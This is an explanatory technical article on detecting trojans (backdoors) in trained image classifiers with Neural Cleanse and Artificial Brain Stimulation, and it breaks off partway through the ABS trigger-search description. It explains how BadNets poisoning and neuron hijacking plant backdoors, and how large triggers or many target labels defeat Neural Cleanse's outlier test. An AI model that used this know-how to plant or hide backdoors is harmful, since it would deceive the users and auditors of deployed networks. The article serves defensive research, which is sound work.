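# Neural Cleanse, ABS and K-Arm: scanning trained networks for trojans

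## What a trojan scanner is given and what it must decide

A trojan, also called a backdoor, is hidden behaviour planted in a neural network that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, the trigger. In an image classifier, the trigger may be a coloured square in one corner of the picture. It makes the network assign the picture to a class the attacker chose, the target label. On pictures without the trigger, the network performs like one without a trojan, so a person who downloads a trained classifier, or pays another company to train it, cannot find the trojan by measuring accuracy on ordinary test images. A trojan scanner takes the trained network, searches for a pattern that would act as a trigger, and uses the result to decide whether someone planted one. Neural Cleanse and Artificial Brain Stimulation (ABS), both from 2019, and K-Arm, from 2021, all work this way.

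### Labels and scores

An image classifier turns the pixel values of a picture into one number per class. It does so in layers of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant and applies a simple non-linear function, and the result is the neuron's activation. The last hidden layer leaves a list of activations, f(x), for the picture x. From this list the network computes a score for each class i:

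z_i = w_i · f(x) + b_i

Each class i has its own weights w_i and constant b_i, and the scores z_i are called logits. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one, and the network outputs the class with the highest probability. For example, logits of 5, 2 and 1 become probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017.

A trigger has to work through the same arithmetic. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, describe its effect as a shift δ in the last hidden layer, from f(x) to f(x) + δ. The trojan succeeds if the shift lifts the logit of the target label t above the logit of every other class j:

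(w_t − w_j) · (f(x) + δ) + (b_t − b_j) > 0

This has to hold for almost any picture x, including pictures that plainly belong to another class. The attacker must find weights that make it hold without changing the answers on clean pictures.

### How a trojan gets into a network

The simplest way to plant a trojan is to poison the training data. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes a customer who sends a network design and a training set to an outside company. The customer accepts the trained network if it reaches an agreed accuracy on images the customer has kept back. A dishonest trainer adds copies of randomly chosen training images, with the trigger stamped on them and the label changed, and trains on the combined set. The network learns the trigger as another feature that predicts a label.

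Gu and colleagues used a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner as the trigger for handwritten digits, and tested it on all 90 combinations of a true digit and a false label. The error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the network failed to give the false label to at most 0.09% of the triggered digits. They then trained a street-sign network whose trigger was a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note. It classified 90.3% of the triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs, and its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network without the trojan. When they stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This network would have passed the customer's acceptance test, because none of the held-out images contains a yellow square.

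An attacker can also start from somebody else's finished network. *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2018) describes how to do this without any of the original training data, using a method now known as neuron hijacking. The attacker chooses an area of the image for the trigger, such as the outline of a logo, and an internal neuron that responds readily to the pixels there. A program tunes those pixels until the neuron's activation is far above its usual value; in the paper's illustration, it rises from 0.1 to 10. To replace the missing training data, the program also builds an artificial image for each class, adjusting pixels until the network confidently assigns it to that class. The attacker then retrains the layers between the chosen neuron and the output, using each artificial image twice, once unchanged with its own label and once stamped with the trigger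 and given the target label.

The whole procedure takes minutes to hours. After Liu and colleagues applied it to a public face-recognition network, the network identified stamped photographs of other people as the actor A.J. Buckley. The attack added an average of 2.35% to the error on the original test data across five networks, whose tasks ranged from speech recognition to driving. Mostly the same group at Purdue University later built ABS and K-Arm.

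The standard measure of a trojan's strength is its attack success rate, the share of inputs carrying the trigger that the network assigns to the target label. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) pairs it with accuracy on clean inputs. A network with a successful trojan is about as accurate on clean inputs as one without a trojan, and an attacker who controls the training can bring the attack success rate close to 100%.

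Trojans also differ in which pictures they affect. A universal trojan's trigger sends pictures of any class to the target label. A label-specific trojan's trigger works only on pictures from one or more victim classes, as when an attacker wants only stop signs to be classified as speed limit signs. Looking for label-specific trojans makes the search larger, because a network with ten classes has ten possible targets for a universal trojan but 90 ordered pairs of victim and target for a label-specific one.

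### The defender's position

A company that still holds the training data can search it for images stamped with a trigger. One that already runs the network can check each picture as it arrives. STRIP does this by heavily perturbing the picture and measuring how much the predicted class varies. The prediction soon changes for an ordinary picture but tends to stay the same for one with a trigger. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *ABS*, object that such checks assume the network is already known to contain a trojan, and that deciding whether it does is the harder problem. A scanner has to decide this before any triggered picture turns up.

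The US intelligence research agency IARPA set the same task in TrojAI, its programme and public competition for trojan detectors. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), it did so because many organisations get their networks from vendors or open repositories and can see little or none of the data and training behind them.

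What the defender does have is the network itself, with all its weights. She can run it on any picture, read the activation of any neuron, and compute how a change in each pixel would change each logit. She also has some clean images, though detectors differ in how many they require:

- Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, assume a set of correctly labelled images and the computing power to work with them. In their experiments they used the training set, and found that test images served about as well.
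- ABS needs at least one image per class.
- Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization*, work with fewer than 20 per class.
- *CLIP-Inspector* (2026), written for networks that link images and text, makes do with about 1,000 unlabelled pictures from outside the network's own task.

The defender does not know whether the network has a trojan. If it does, she does not know the target label or whether the trojan is universal, and she does not have the trigger or any picture that contains it. She usually lacks the training data too.

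A scanner must use what it is given to decide whether the network contains a trojan. Neural Cleanse also aims to identify the target label and reconstruct the trigger well enough to help remove the trojan. It assumes that the attacker has not targeted most labels. ABS assumes that each target label has a single trigger, and K-Arm assumes that the trigger is limited in size. An attacker who knows these assumptions can violate them.

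### The shortcut into the target class

Wang and colleagues illustrate the reasoning behind such searches with three classes on a line. Every image is a point on the line, with class A on the left, B in the middle and C on the right. Suppose that A's region ends at 1 and the farthest C image is at 2.8. A single change that turns every B and C image into an A must then shift them by at least 1.8, because it has to move that farthest image across all of B.

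When an attacker plants a universal trojan with target label A, the network gains a second direction, perpendicular to the line, that measures how much of the trigger an image contains. The network classifies any image far enough along this direction as A, wherever the image is on the line. If the trigger has size 0.3, a step of 0.3 in this direction is a shortcut into A from anywhere else on the line.

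Put generally, let |T_t| be the size of a trigger aimed at label t, and let δ_t be the smallest single change that sends the images of all other classes to t. For every untouched label i, the argument is that

δ_t ≤ |T_t| ≪ δ_i

The left-hand part follows almost from logic alone. The trigger is a change that sends all those images to t, so the smallest such change cannot be larger than the trigger. The guarantee is slightly weaker if the trigger fails on some images. A defender who has never seen the trigger can therefore estimate δ for each label by optimisation and look for a label where it is abnormally low.

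The right-hand part assumes that uninfected classes are hard to reach and that the attacker has kept the trigger small. Wang and colleagues expect small triggers because large ones are easier to notice. The ABS paper disputes this, arguing that nobody sees the trigger until the attack begins, and that being noticed may not matter much by then. It also notes that researchers have taken an interest in triggers covering 2% to 25% of the image. At the upper end of that range, a trigger may be no smaller than the change that an uninfected class requires.

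The same geometry explains why ABS needs so few images. In a clean network, the images of one class occupy local patches of the input space. Liu and colleagues picture the trojaned region as a sharp ridge across the entire space, so a search that starts from almost any image should find it. But a label-specific trojan's shortcut starts only in the victim class, so a search that tries to move all classes at once can miss it.

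Triggers are easy to confuse with adversarial examples, which are slight changes to an image that make a network misclassify it. An adversarial example is computed for one image and usually has no effect on others. It also works on networks that nobody has tampered with. One easily misclassified image is therefore no evidence of a trojan, so a scanner looks for a single pattern that causes a whole set of images to be misclassified.

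Even that is not conclusive, because clean networks are also vulnerable to universal adversarial patches, patterns that fool the network on many different pictures. Gao and colleagues call such a patch a "ghost" backdoor. They note that, unlike with a planted backdoor, the attacker cannot choose what the patch looks like, and that it usually succeeds much less often, especially when the attacker wants a particular label. A scanner's search can find such a patch in a clean network. Reese and colleagues also found that networks often learn exploitable weaknesses, which they call "natural" trojans, from clean training data. A search will therefore nearly always find some candidate trigger, and the verdict depends on how the scanner interprets it.

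### Comparing detectors

The two main alternatives to scanning are training-based and specificity-based detection. A training-based detector is a classifier trained on many clean and many trojaned networks to tell the two apart. A specificity-based detector relies on how selectively a trojan responds to its own trigger over other patterns. Reese and colleagues judge that trigger inversion, which recovers a candidate trigger by optimisation, was arguably the most successful approach across TrojAI, especially as networks grew, though it needs far more computation than statistics on the weights.

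Detectors of all these kinds can give each network a suspicion score, and researchers often compare detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen trojaned network scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Suppose three trojaned networks score 9, 6 and 3, and three clean ones score 5, 2 and 1. The trojaned network scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, all except 3 against 5, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 89%. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%. Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023), in *The Trojan Detection Challenge*, used AUROC to rank the entries in a public contest.

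AUROC does not supply a threshold, so whoever runs a scan still has to choose one. With a threshold of 4, the detector in this example flags two of the three trojaned networks and one of the three clean ones. With a threshold of 5.5, it flags the same two trojaned networks and none of the clean ones.

False alarms matter more in practice than in a contest. Half of the networks in Mazeika and colleagues' detection track contained trojans, whereas most networks uploaded to a platform are presumably clean. Yu and colleagues, who have in mind platforms that must audit thousands of updated networks, report that their detector flags 97.17% of trojaned networks and 0.95% of clean ones. If it scanned 10,000 networks, 100 of them trojaned, it would catch about 97 and wrongly flag about 94 clean ones, so only about half of its alarms would be correct. If only ten were trojaned, more than nine in ten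 alarms would be false. With 100 trojaned networks, a detector that caught just as many but flagged 5% of clean networks would raise 495 false alarms, and somebody would have to investigate each one.

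## Neural Cleanse: finding the smallest trigger for each class

For each class in a network, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest trigger that makes the network assign pictures of other classes to that class. It flags the network if one class needs a much smaller trigger than the rest. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) lists it as the first method to reconstruct triggers.

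### The search for one class

A program that searches for a trigger needs a way to describe every trigger it might try. Wang and colleagues use two arrays. The pattern Δ gives a colour for each pixel. The mask m gives each pixel a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly the pattern overwrites the picture there. Stamping the trigger on a picture x produces a new picture x':

x' = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

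The formula applies to each pixel separately, and the red, green and blue values of a pixel share one mask value. A mask value of 0 leaves the pixel unchanged, and a value of 1 replaces it with the pattern's pixel. With a mask value of 0.25, a brightness of 200 in the picture and 40 in the pattern combine to 0.75 × 200 + 0.25 × 40 = 160.

The size of a trigger is the sum of the mask's entries, called the L1 norm and written |m|. A solid 4×4 square has a norm of 16, the number of pixels it covers. A faint pattern spread over the whole picture can also have a large norm, because partly overwritten pixels count too. For example, overwriting all 1,024 pixels of a 32×32 picture at a strength of 0.1 gives a norm of about 102.

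Earlier attacks used masks containing only 0s and 1s. Neural Cleanse also allows the values in between because they make the search feasible. A 32×32 picture has 2^1024 possible masks of 0s and 1s, far too many to try. If the entries can vary continuously, the program can compute how a slight change in each one would affect the result, then adjust them all together to improve it. The search program, *visualizer.py* (Wang, 2018), keeps the entries in range by optimising an unrestricted number u for each pixel and setting m to (tanh u + 1)/2, which always lies between 0 and 1. It treats the colours of the pattern the same way.

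For a candidate label t, the program looks for the mask and pattern that minimise the following quantity, averaged over the clean pictures:

−log p_t(x') + λ · |m|

Here p_t(x') is the probability the network assigns to label t when the picture carries the trigger. The first term is the cross-entropy, which is near zero when the network is confident of label t and grows as that probability falls. For the three probabilities in the previous section's example, 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, the cross-entropy is about 0.07 if t is the first class and about 3.1 if t is the second. The second term penalizes larger triggers, and λ sets how strongly. The network's weights stay fixed throughout.

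If λ is too large, the mask shrinks until the trigger stops working. If it is too small, the mask keeps pixels that the trigger does not need. Wang and colleagues therefore adjust λ during the search so that more than 99% of the clean pictures still go to the candidate label. In Wang's program this works as follows:

- λ starts at 0, so the program first looks for any trigger that works, whatever its size.
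- After ten successive steps with a success rate of at least 99%, λ takes a starting value that the user has supplied.
- From then on, ten successive steps at or above 99% multiply λ by 1.5, and ten successive steps below 99% divide it by about 1.84.
- The program keeps the smallest mask that has reached 99% so far. It stops once λ has gone both up and down and 20 successive steps have each failed to shrink the best mask by more than 1%, or when it runs out of steps.

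All this is meant to make the classes comparable. A mask that moves 80% of the pictures to the target class can be smaller than one that moves 99%, so comparing their norms would be misleading. Wang and colleagues found that the exact success threshold made little difference to detection. But if no mask for a class ever reaches 99%, Wang's program returns the last mask it tried, and the norm of that failed trigger is compared with the others. Anyone who runs the scan should therefore check the success rates in the log before looking at the norms.

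### The outlier test

The program repeats the search for every label, so a network with ten classes yields ten masks. If the network has a universal trojan, the mask for the target label should be unusually small. Neural Cleanse compares each mask with those of the other classes in the same network rather than with a fixed number of pixels, because mask sizes depend on the size of the pictures and on how different the classes look.

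The usual yardstick for such a comparison, the standard deviation, has a drawback here: one extreme value inflates it and so partly hides itself. Neural Cleanse uses the median absolute deviation (MAD), which a few extreme values barely affect. To calculate it, one takes the median of all the norms, then the distance of each norm from that median, and then the median of those distances. Multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 puts it on the same scale as the standard deviation of normally distributed data. If s_i is the norm of the mask for class i, the anomaly index of that class is

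A_i = |s_i − median(s)| / (1.4826 · MAD)

Neural Cleanse flags a class if its index is above 2 and its mask's norm is below the median. It ignores classes with unusually large masks, because a large mask only means the class is hard to reach. The index of the whole network is the index of its smallest mask.

Suppose the ten masks of an invented network have these norms:

16, 62, 70, 75, 78, 81, 84, 88, 93, 99

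The median norm is 79.5, and the median of the ten classes' distances from it is 9. Multiplying this distance by 1.4826 gives 13.3. The first class lies 63.5 below the median norm, so its anomaly index is 63.5/13.3, or about 4.8, and the scan reports a trojan with the first class as the target label. The second class, with a norm of 62, lies 17.5 below the median and has an index of only 1.3. In this network, the scan flags only masks with a norm below about 53.

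Now suppose the attacker has planted five trojans, each with its own target label:

16, 18, 20, 22, 24, 81, 84, 88, 93, 99

The median falls in the gap between the two groups, at 52.5. Every class is now far from it, so the MAD rises to 33.5. The smallest mask is still 16, but its index is only 36.5/(1.4826 × 33.5), or about 0.7, so the scan doesn't flag it. No mask could be flagged, because its norm would have to be below −46 and a norm can't be negative. The test fails suddenly, since with only four target labels, at 16, 18, 20 and 22, and the other six classes at 78, 81, 84, 88, 93 and 99, the index of the smallest mask would be 2.6 and the scan would flag all four.

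Neural Cleanse will pass any two-class network, with or without a trojan. The median of two norms lies halfway between them, so both are equally far from it, and the index is always 1/1.4826, or about 0.67. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*.

Wang and colleagues interpret an index above 2 as a probability of more than 95% that the class is an outlier. That figure assumes a normal distribution and applies to one class at a time. If the norms of untouched classes were normally distributed, about 2.3% of them would fall far enough below the median to be flagged by chance. A clean network with 43 classes would then have about a 63% chance of having at least one class flagged. Real norms may not be normally distributed, so the index is better treated as a score than as a probability.

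Wang and colleagues distribute their code with sample output from a scan of a network that recognises 43 kinds of German traffic sign. The median norm is 64.5, and label 33 stands out with a norm of 16.1. The printed MAD is 13.24 and the anomaly index is 3.65. Since (64.5 − 16.1)/13.24 is 3.65, the printed MAD must already include the factor of 1.4826. Applying the factor again would give an index of 2.5.

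According to the same page, several users got poor results because they configured the programs incorrectly. The user has to set the picture size, the number of classes and the format of the pixel values the network takes as input. The outlier test analyses whichever masks are in its folder, so leaving out some classes changes the median and the MAD.

*Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (2019) reports that lowering the threshold does not help, because the scan then flags too many clean networks. It instead proposes a p-value for the most extreme class, which accounts for the number of classes. In its experiments, a wide range of thresholds on this p-value gave nearly the same results.

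### The 2019 experiments

Wang and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse on six trojaned networks. They trained four on poisoned data, as in BadNets, to recognise handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset, with 10 classes), German traffic signs (GTSRB, 43 classes), people in YouTube videos (YouTube Face, 1,283 classes) and public figures (PubFig, 65 classes). The trigger was a white square in the bottom right corner that covered roughly 1% of the picture, and it succeeded on at least 97% of test pictures. The other two networks recognised 2,622 people and came from the inventors of neuron hijacking. One had a square as its trigger and the other a watermark made of text and a symbol, each covering 7% of the picture.

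All six trojaned networks had an anomaly index above 3, and their clean counterparts were all below 2. The scan flagged the true target label in every trojaned network. It flagged no other labels in four of them, but it also flagged one untouched label in the hijacked network with the square trigger and 23 in the YouTube Face network.

Wang and colleagues do not regard these extra labels as a problem. They argue that the labels really are easier to reach than most, and that a user may want to know that. Repairing them along with the true target reduced accuracy by less than 1%. This position is reasonable for a defender who wants to repair the network, but less so for one who wants to identify the attacker's target, since she would have 24 candidates. The number of extra labels, 23, is not surprising, because a threshold of 2 would flag about 29 of 1,282 untouched labels by chance if the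 norms were normally distributed. Oddly, the clean YouTube Face network had no flagged labels, which suggests that its norms had a much shorter lower tail than a normal distribution.

The experiments are weak evidence for the threshold. They included only five clean networks, because the two hijacked networks share a clean original, and five is too few to tell whether the scan would wrongly flag one clean network in ten or one in a thousand. The networks were also fairly shallow by later standards, and Qiu and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse mostly failed on deeper ones.

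The table below compares the sizes of the recovered triggers with those of the real ones in the experiments. The last column measures the overlap between two sets of neurons, each containing the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer that respond most strongly to one of the triggers. The overlap is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

| Network | Norm of planted trigger | Norm of recovered trigger | Overlap in neurons |
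|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 | 12.0 | 0.807 |
| GTSRB | 16 | 14.7 | 0.892 |
| YouTube Face | 25 | 22.8 | 0.583 |
| PubFig | 576 | 171.1 | 0.775 |
| Hijacked, square | 3,481 | 311.2 | 0.104 |
| Hijacked, watermark | 3,598 | 574.2 | 0.117 |

In the four poisoned networks, the recovered trigger appeared in the same place as the planted one and looked roughly like it, though some pixels were missing and others had the wrong colour. Wang and colleagues explain that the network may not have learned the square's exact shape and colour, and that the penalty on trigger size removes any pixel that isn't needed for the trigger to work.

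In the two hijacked networks, the recovered trigger was in a different part of the picture, looked nothing like the original and was about 11 times smaller in one network and 6 times smaller in the other. Across all six networks, the recovered triggers still worked on more than 97.5% of pictures, slightly more than the planted ones. Hijacking strengthens the response of chosen neurons, and Wang and colleagues think this unavoidably affects other neurons too, so many different patterns set off the trojan. The search then finds the smallest of these patterns.

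This helps detection, because the index depends on the size of the smallest pattern that works, however large the attacker's own trigger is. But the recovered trigger may not show what the attacker will put in front of the camera.

### Attacks that strain the method

Wang and colleagues also tried to defeat their own scanner by changing the trigger's appearance. They replaced the white square with a square of randomly coloured pixels in all four poisoned networks, and tried triangles and checkerboards on the traffic signs, but the scan detected every one.

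The trigger's size had a larger effect on detection. Neural Cleanse tested progressively larger white squares on GTSRB, from 4×4 pixels to 16×16, a quarter of the picture. Once the square was larger than 14×14, or 19% of the picture, the recovered trigger was about as large as those of the untouched labels and the anomaly index fell below 2. The largest detectable trigger covered 18% of the picture on MNIST and 39% on YouTube Face. Neural Cleanse attributes this difference to the number of classes. With more classes, it takes a larger change to push every picture into one untouched class, so a large trigger is still small by comparison. These limits are directly relevant to the ABS paper's objection that an attacker doesn't need to keep the trigger small.

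Planting several trojans with different target labels could also defeat the scan, as the invented example suggests. The scan handled up to 3 target labels out of 10 on MNIST, 8 out of 43 on GTSRB, 24 out of 65 on PubFig and 375 out of 1,283 on YouTube Face. These limits are 19% to 37% of all labels, so the scan failed well before half the labels were targets.

An attacker may be able to exceed these numbers without any drawback. The MNIST, GTSRB and PubFig networks could learn a separate trigger for every label without losing accuracy. The triggers became less reliable only on YouTube Face, once they targeted more than 15.6% of the labels. The assumption that most labels are untouched therefore depends on the attacker choosing to target only a few, since the network can usually learn more triggers.

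In these experiments the searches still worked, and only the outlier test failed. On GTSRB every target label still had a smaller norm than every untouched one, and the recovered triggers still resembled the planted ones. A defender who sorts the norms can notice a gap that the index does not detect. In the second invented network, for example, five norms lie between 16 and 24 and the next is 81. Wang and colleagues suggest that a cautious defender inspect the recovered triggers by eye. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2022), in *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios*, replace the outlier test with a statistic called expected transferability. It also applies to networks with two classes or several trojans, and they report that one threshold works across different tasks, attacks and search methods.

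When several triggers lead to the same target label, a single scan can miss some of them. Wang and colleagues trained a GTSRB network with nine white squares as triggers, at the corners, edges and centre of the picture, each of which produced the same label more than 90% of the time. One run of the scan found only one of the nine, which is enough to identify the label. But removing that trigger left others in place, and it took three rounds of scanning and repair to bring the success rate of all nine below 5%. A defender who repairs a network should therefore scan it again.

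A search over all classes at once can miss label-specific trojans. To find them, Wang and colleagues propose running a separate search for each pair of victim and target classes, using only pictures of the victim class, and then looking for outliers among the pairs. This worked on the one pair of digits they tested. For a network with N classes, it takes about N times as long as the ordinary scan, so YouTube Face would take around 278 days instead of 5.2 hours. They mention that a divide-and-conquer method might reduce the factor from N to log N, but they did not develop or test one.

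### Running time and early stopping

Even the ordinary scan becomes slow when there are many classes, because each label needs its own search. Wang and colleagues report about ten minutes for the 43 traffic signs. For the 1,283 labels of YouTube Face, they measured an average of 14.6 seconds per label, or 5.2 hours in total, on one Nvidia Titan X graphics card. The hijacked networks are larger and have 2,622 labels, and a full scan of one could take up to 17 days, or about nine minutes per label.

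The search usually finds an approximate trigger within the first few steps and spends most of that time making it slightly smaller, which is wasted effort for a label that is plainly not an outlier. Wang and colleagues therefore begin with a short search for every label and rank the labels by norm after each step. According to the comments in Wang's program, λ is positive from the start of this phase. With λ at 0, the search would not try to keep the early masks small, so ranking them would be pointless.

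On YouTube Face, the short searches stopped after ten steps in a row in which more than 50 of the 100 labels with the smallest masks stayed on the list. The program then ran the full search for those 100 labels and for another 100 chosen at random. The outlier test needs the random labels because without them the median and the MAD would come only from the 100 smallest masks, and the target label would have to stand out among the labels most like it.

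The first phase took 35 minutes and the second 44, about 1.3 hours in total, which is 75% less than the full scan. The anomaly index was 3.92, against 3.91 for the full scan, and the number of wrongly flagged labels fell from 23 to 9. The shortcut drops any target label that is not among the top 100 when the short searches end. In this network, the target label's rank settled after about 12 steps, close to when the short searches stopped. Keeping 100 candidates reduces the risk of dropping the target, but a trigger that the search finds slowly could still be missed.

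### Unlearning the trigger

A defender can reject a network that the scan flags. Wang and colleagues point out that this is not always practical, for instance if she depends on one supplier or cannot train a replacement. They use the recovered trigger to repair the network instead.

Neural Cleanse first tests pruning, which switches off the neurons that respond most to the recovered trigger. In the GTSRB network, switching off 30% of the neurons in the second-to-last layer cut the attack success rate to nearly zero and lowered accuracy by about 5 percentage points. In the hijacked network with the square trigger, the same pruning cut the recovered trigger's success rate to 10.1%, but the attacker's own trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. A defender can test only with the recovered trigger, so she would have concluded that the repair had largely succeeded.

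Unlearning gave better results. It continues training the network on pictures that carry the recovered trigger but keep their correct labels, so the network learns to ignore it. Wang and colleagues took a tenth of the original training pictures, stamped the recovered trigger on a fifth of those, and trained the network on this set for one epoch. For PubFig, which has few pictures, they used the whole training set. The next table gives accuracy on clean pictures and the success rate of the attacker's original trigger, before and after unlearning. The last column gives that success rate after the same amount of training on clean pictures alone.

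| Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Attack success before | Attack success after | Attack success after clean training only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.54% | 97.69% | 99.90% | 0.57% | 93.37% |
| GTSRB | 96.51% | 92.91% | 97.40% | 0.14% | 95.69% |
| YouTube Face | 97.50% | 97.90% | 97.20% | 6.70% | 95.10% |
| PubFig | 95.69% | 97.38% | 97.03% | 6.09% | 93.30% |
| Hijacked, square | 70.80% | 79.20% | 99.90% | 3.70% | 10.91% |
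| Hijacked, watermark | 71.40% | 78.80% | 97.60% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Further training on clean pictures alone left the trojans in the four poisoned networks almost intact, whereas training with the recovered trigger reduced the attack success rate to less than 7%. The largest loss of accuracy was 3.6 percentage points, on GTSRB.

The hijacked networks are weaker evidence, since training on clean pictures alone removed most of one trojan and all of the other. Wang and colleagues suggest that hijacking depends on a few finely adjusted neurons, which any further training disturbs. That would also explain why these two networks became more accurate. Hijacking had lowered their accuracy from 77.2%, and the extra training raised it above that level.

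Unlearning takes between a tenth and a hundredth of the computation needed to train a network from scratch. Getting the images may be harder, because these repairs used original training data, which the defender usually lacks.

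## Artificial Brain Stimulation: finding a trigger through single neurons

Neural Cleanse works from the network's outputs and needs a separate search for every class, whereas Artificial Brain Stimulation (ABS) starts from the neurons inside the network. ABS changes the activation of one neuron at a time, records how each label's logit changes, and runs a trigger search only for the few neurons with the most suspicious effects. Liu and colleagues developed ABS and named it after electrical brain stimulation, a 19th-century technique in which an experimenter applies a current to selected neurons in a living brain and observes the effect.

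### Why one neuron and one image may be enough

In a poisoned training set, only the trigger distinguishes a stamped picture from its original, so the network learns the trigger as a strong feature of the target label. Liu and colleagues argue that one or a few inner neurons come to represent this feature, and they call these neurons compromised. When a compromised neuron's activation falls within a certain range, the network outputs the target label almost regardless of the other neurons.

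The ABS paper gives an example with two neurons, α and β, in one layer of a network that distinguishes airplanes from cars. On a clean picture of an airplane, α has an activation of 20 and the output for "car" is 0.1. When the picture contains the trigger, α's activation rises to 70 and the output for "car" rises to 1.2. Before the attack, the network predicted "car" only for certain combinations of α and β. After the attack, it predicts "car" whenever α is near 70, regardless of β.

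A defender can therefore start from any clean image, whatever value it gives β, raise α to 70 by hand, and see the output for "car" jump, so ABS may need only one image per class. More images still help. According to the notes Yingqi Liu distributes with the code, the results are more stable with 50 images than with ten.

### The neuron stimulation function

To test a neuron, ABS runs a clean picture through the network and stores the activations in that neuron's layer. It then replaces the neuron's activation with a variable x, keeps the layer's other neurons at their stored values, and computes the remaining layers. Each label's logit is now a function of x, which Liu and colleagues call the neuron stimulation function. In a network with ten classes, each neuron has ten such functions per picture.

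The shape of these functions follows from the ReLU, the non-linear step in most image classifiers, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose that α has the activation x, that β stays at 1, and that the next layer has two neurons:

γ = ReLU(x + β − 3) = ReLU(x − 2)

θ = ReLU(x − β − 3) = ReLU(x − 4)

A neuron in the layer after that combines them:

κ = ReLU(γ − 3θ)

Up to x = 2, γ and θ are both zero, so κ is zero. Between 2 and 4, only γ is active, and κ rises from 0 to 2. Beyond 4, θ grows too, and γ − 3θ equals (x − 2) − 3(x − 4), or 10 − 2x. This falls to zero at x = 5, and the ReLU keeps κ at zero beyond that. The graph of κ is a narrow peak made of straight lines, with bends at 2, 4 and 5. Every stimulation function in a ReLU network is piecewise linear, because between two bends each ReLU either passes its input unchanged or returns zero, and a weighted sum of straight lines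 is a straight line.

One could compute the function exactly by finding all its bends layer by layer, but their number can grow exponentially with the number of layers. If each layer has N neurons, the first layer after α can produce N bends, which divide the range of x into N + 1 segments. Each neuron in the next layer can add another bend within each segment, for roughly N² in total, and after k layers the upper bound is on the order of N^k. For five layers of 100 neurons, that is ten billion. Real networks have far fewer bends than this worst case, but Liu and colleagues' exact program still took hours on a ResNet, a common deep architecture.

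ABS therefore samples the function by running the later layers with different values of x, starting from the neuron's activation on the picture and moving in both directions. The lower limit is zero, since a ReLU neuron cannot have a negative activation, but there is no known upper limit. When the slopes for all labels have stayed constant over several samples, ABS takes exponentially larger steps to confirm that they remain constant, and then stops.

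The samples must be close enough together to catch a narrow peak. ABS checks whether three successive samples lie on a straight line and, if they do not, takes more samples between them. This check alone can miss a peak. In the example above, κ has a peak at 4, but its samples at 1, 5 and 9 are all zero and so lie on a line. ABS reduces this risk by deliberately sampling different labels at different points. Suppose κ is added to the target label's logit and subtracted from another label's logit, which is otherwise 6. Samples of that second logit at 3, 7 and 11 are 5, 6 and 6, which do not lie on a line, so ABS samples this stretch more densely. A sample at 4 then reveals the peak in the target label's function. To save time, ABS also accepts points that lie almost on a line, so it can still miss a peak that barely affects any of the samples.

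Sampling removes the exponential growth with depth, but ABS must still stimulate every neuron. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* points out that the computation required is proportional to the total number of neurons.

### Choosing the candidates

ABS next reduces these functions to one score per neuron. For each label and picture, it computes the lift, which is the highest value of the stimulation function minus the label's logit on the unaltered picture. It then takes each label's minimum lift across the pictures that don't already belong to that label. The neuron's score is the difference between the largest and second-largest of these minimums across labels.

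In the following invented example, the table lists the two labels that each of three neurons lifts most reliably.

| Neuron | Label | Lift, picture 1 | Lift, picture 2 | Lift, picture 3 | Minimum lift | Neuron's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | deer | 7 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 0.5 |
| A | horse | 8 | 6.5 | 7 | 6.5 | |
| B | airplane | 6 | 5 | 5.5 | 5 | 4.5 |
| B | ship | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | |
| C | frog | 12 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
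| C | truck | 0.2 | 3 | 1 | 0.2 | |

Neuron C has the largest lift on any single picture, 12, but hardly affects the third picture. A universal trojan's trigger has to work on nearly every picture, so ABS compares the neurons by their minimum lift across the pictures, which rules out C. Neuron A has the largest minimum lift, 7, but it lifts "horse" almost as much as "deer". It probably responds to something the two animals share, such as four legs, whereas a compromised neuron should raise only the target label. ABS therefore chooses neuron B, although its lift of 5 is smaller than A's.

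In practice, ABS keeps the ten highest-scoring neurons and searches for a trigger through each, so the number of searches doesn't grow with the number of classes.

### From a neuron to a trigger

A high score doesn't prove that a neuron is compromised, because ABS may set the neuron's activation to values that no picture would ever produce. In a trojaned network for handwritten digits, Liu and colleagues found a harmless neuron and a compromised one with similar stimulation functions. They ran the network on all the pictures they had, with and without the trigger. The harmless neuron's activation never rose above 1.8, which was too low to reach the peak of its stimulation function, while a picture with the trigger raised the compromised neuron's activation to 10.4.

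ABS therefore looks for a pattern that produces the suspicious activation from an actual picture. It stamps a pattern on the picture x through a mask m, with the same formula as Neural Cleanse, and adjusts both to minimise

w1 · f2 − w2 · f1 + w3 · |m| − w4 · SSIM(x, x')

Here x' is the altered picture, and the four weights w1 to w4 set the importance of each term:

- f1 is the candidate neuron's activation on the altered picture. The minus sign means that the search tries to increase it.
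- f2 measures how far the other neurons in the layer move from their activations on the clean picture. Keeping it small recreates the conditions of the stimulation, in which those neurons stayed fixed.
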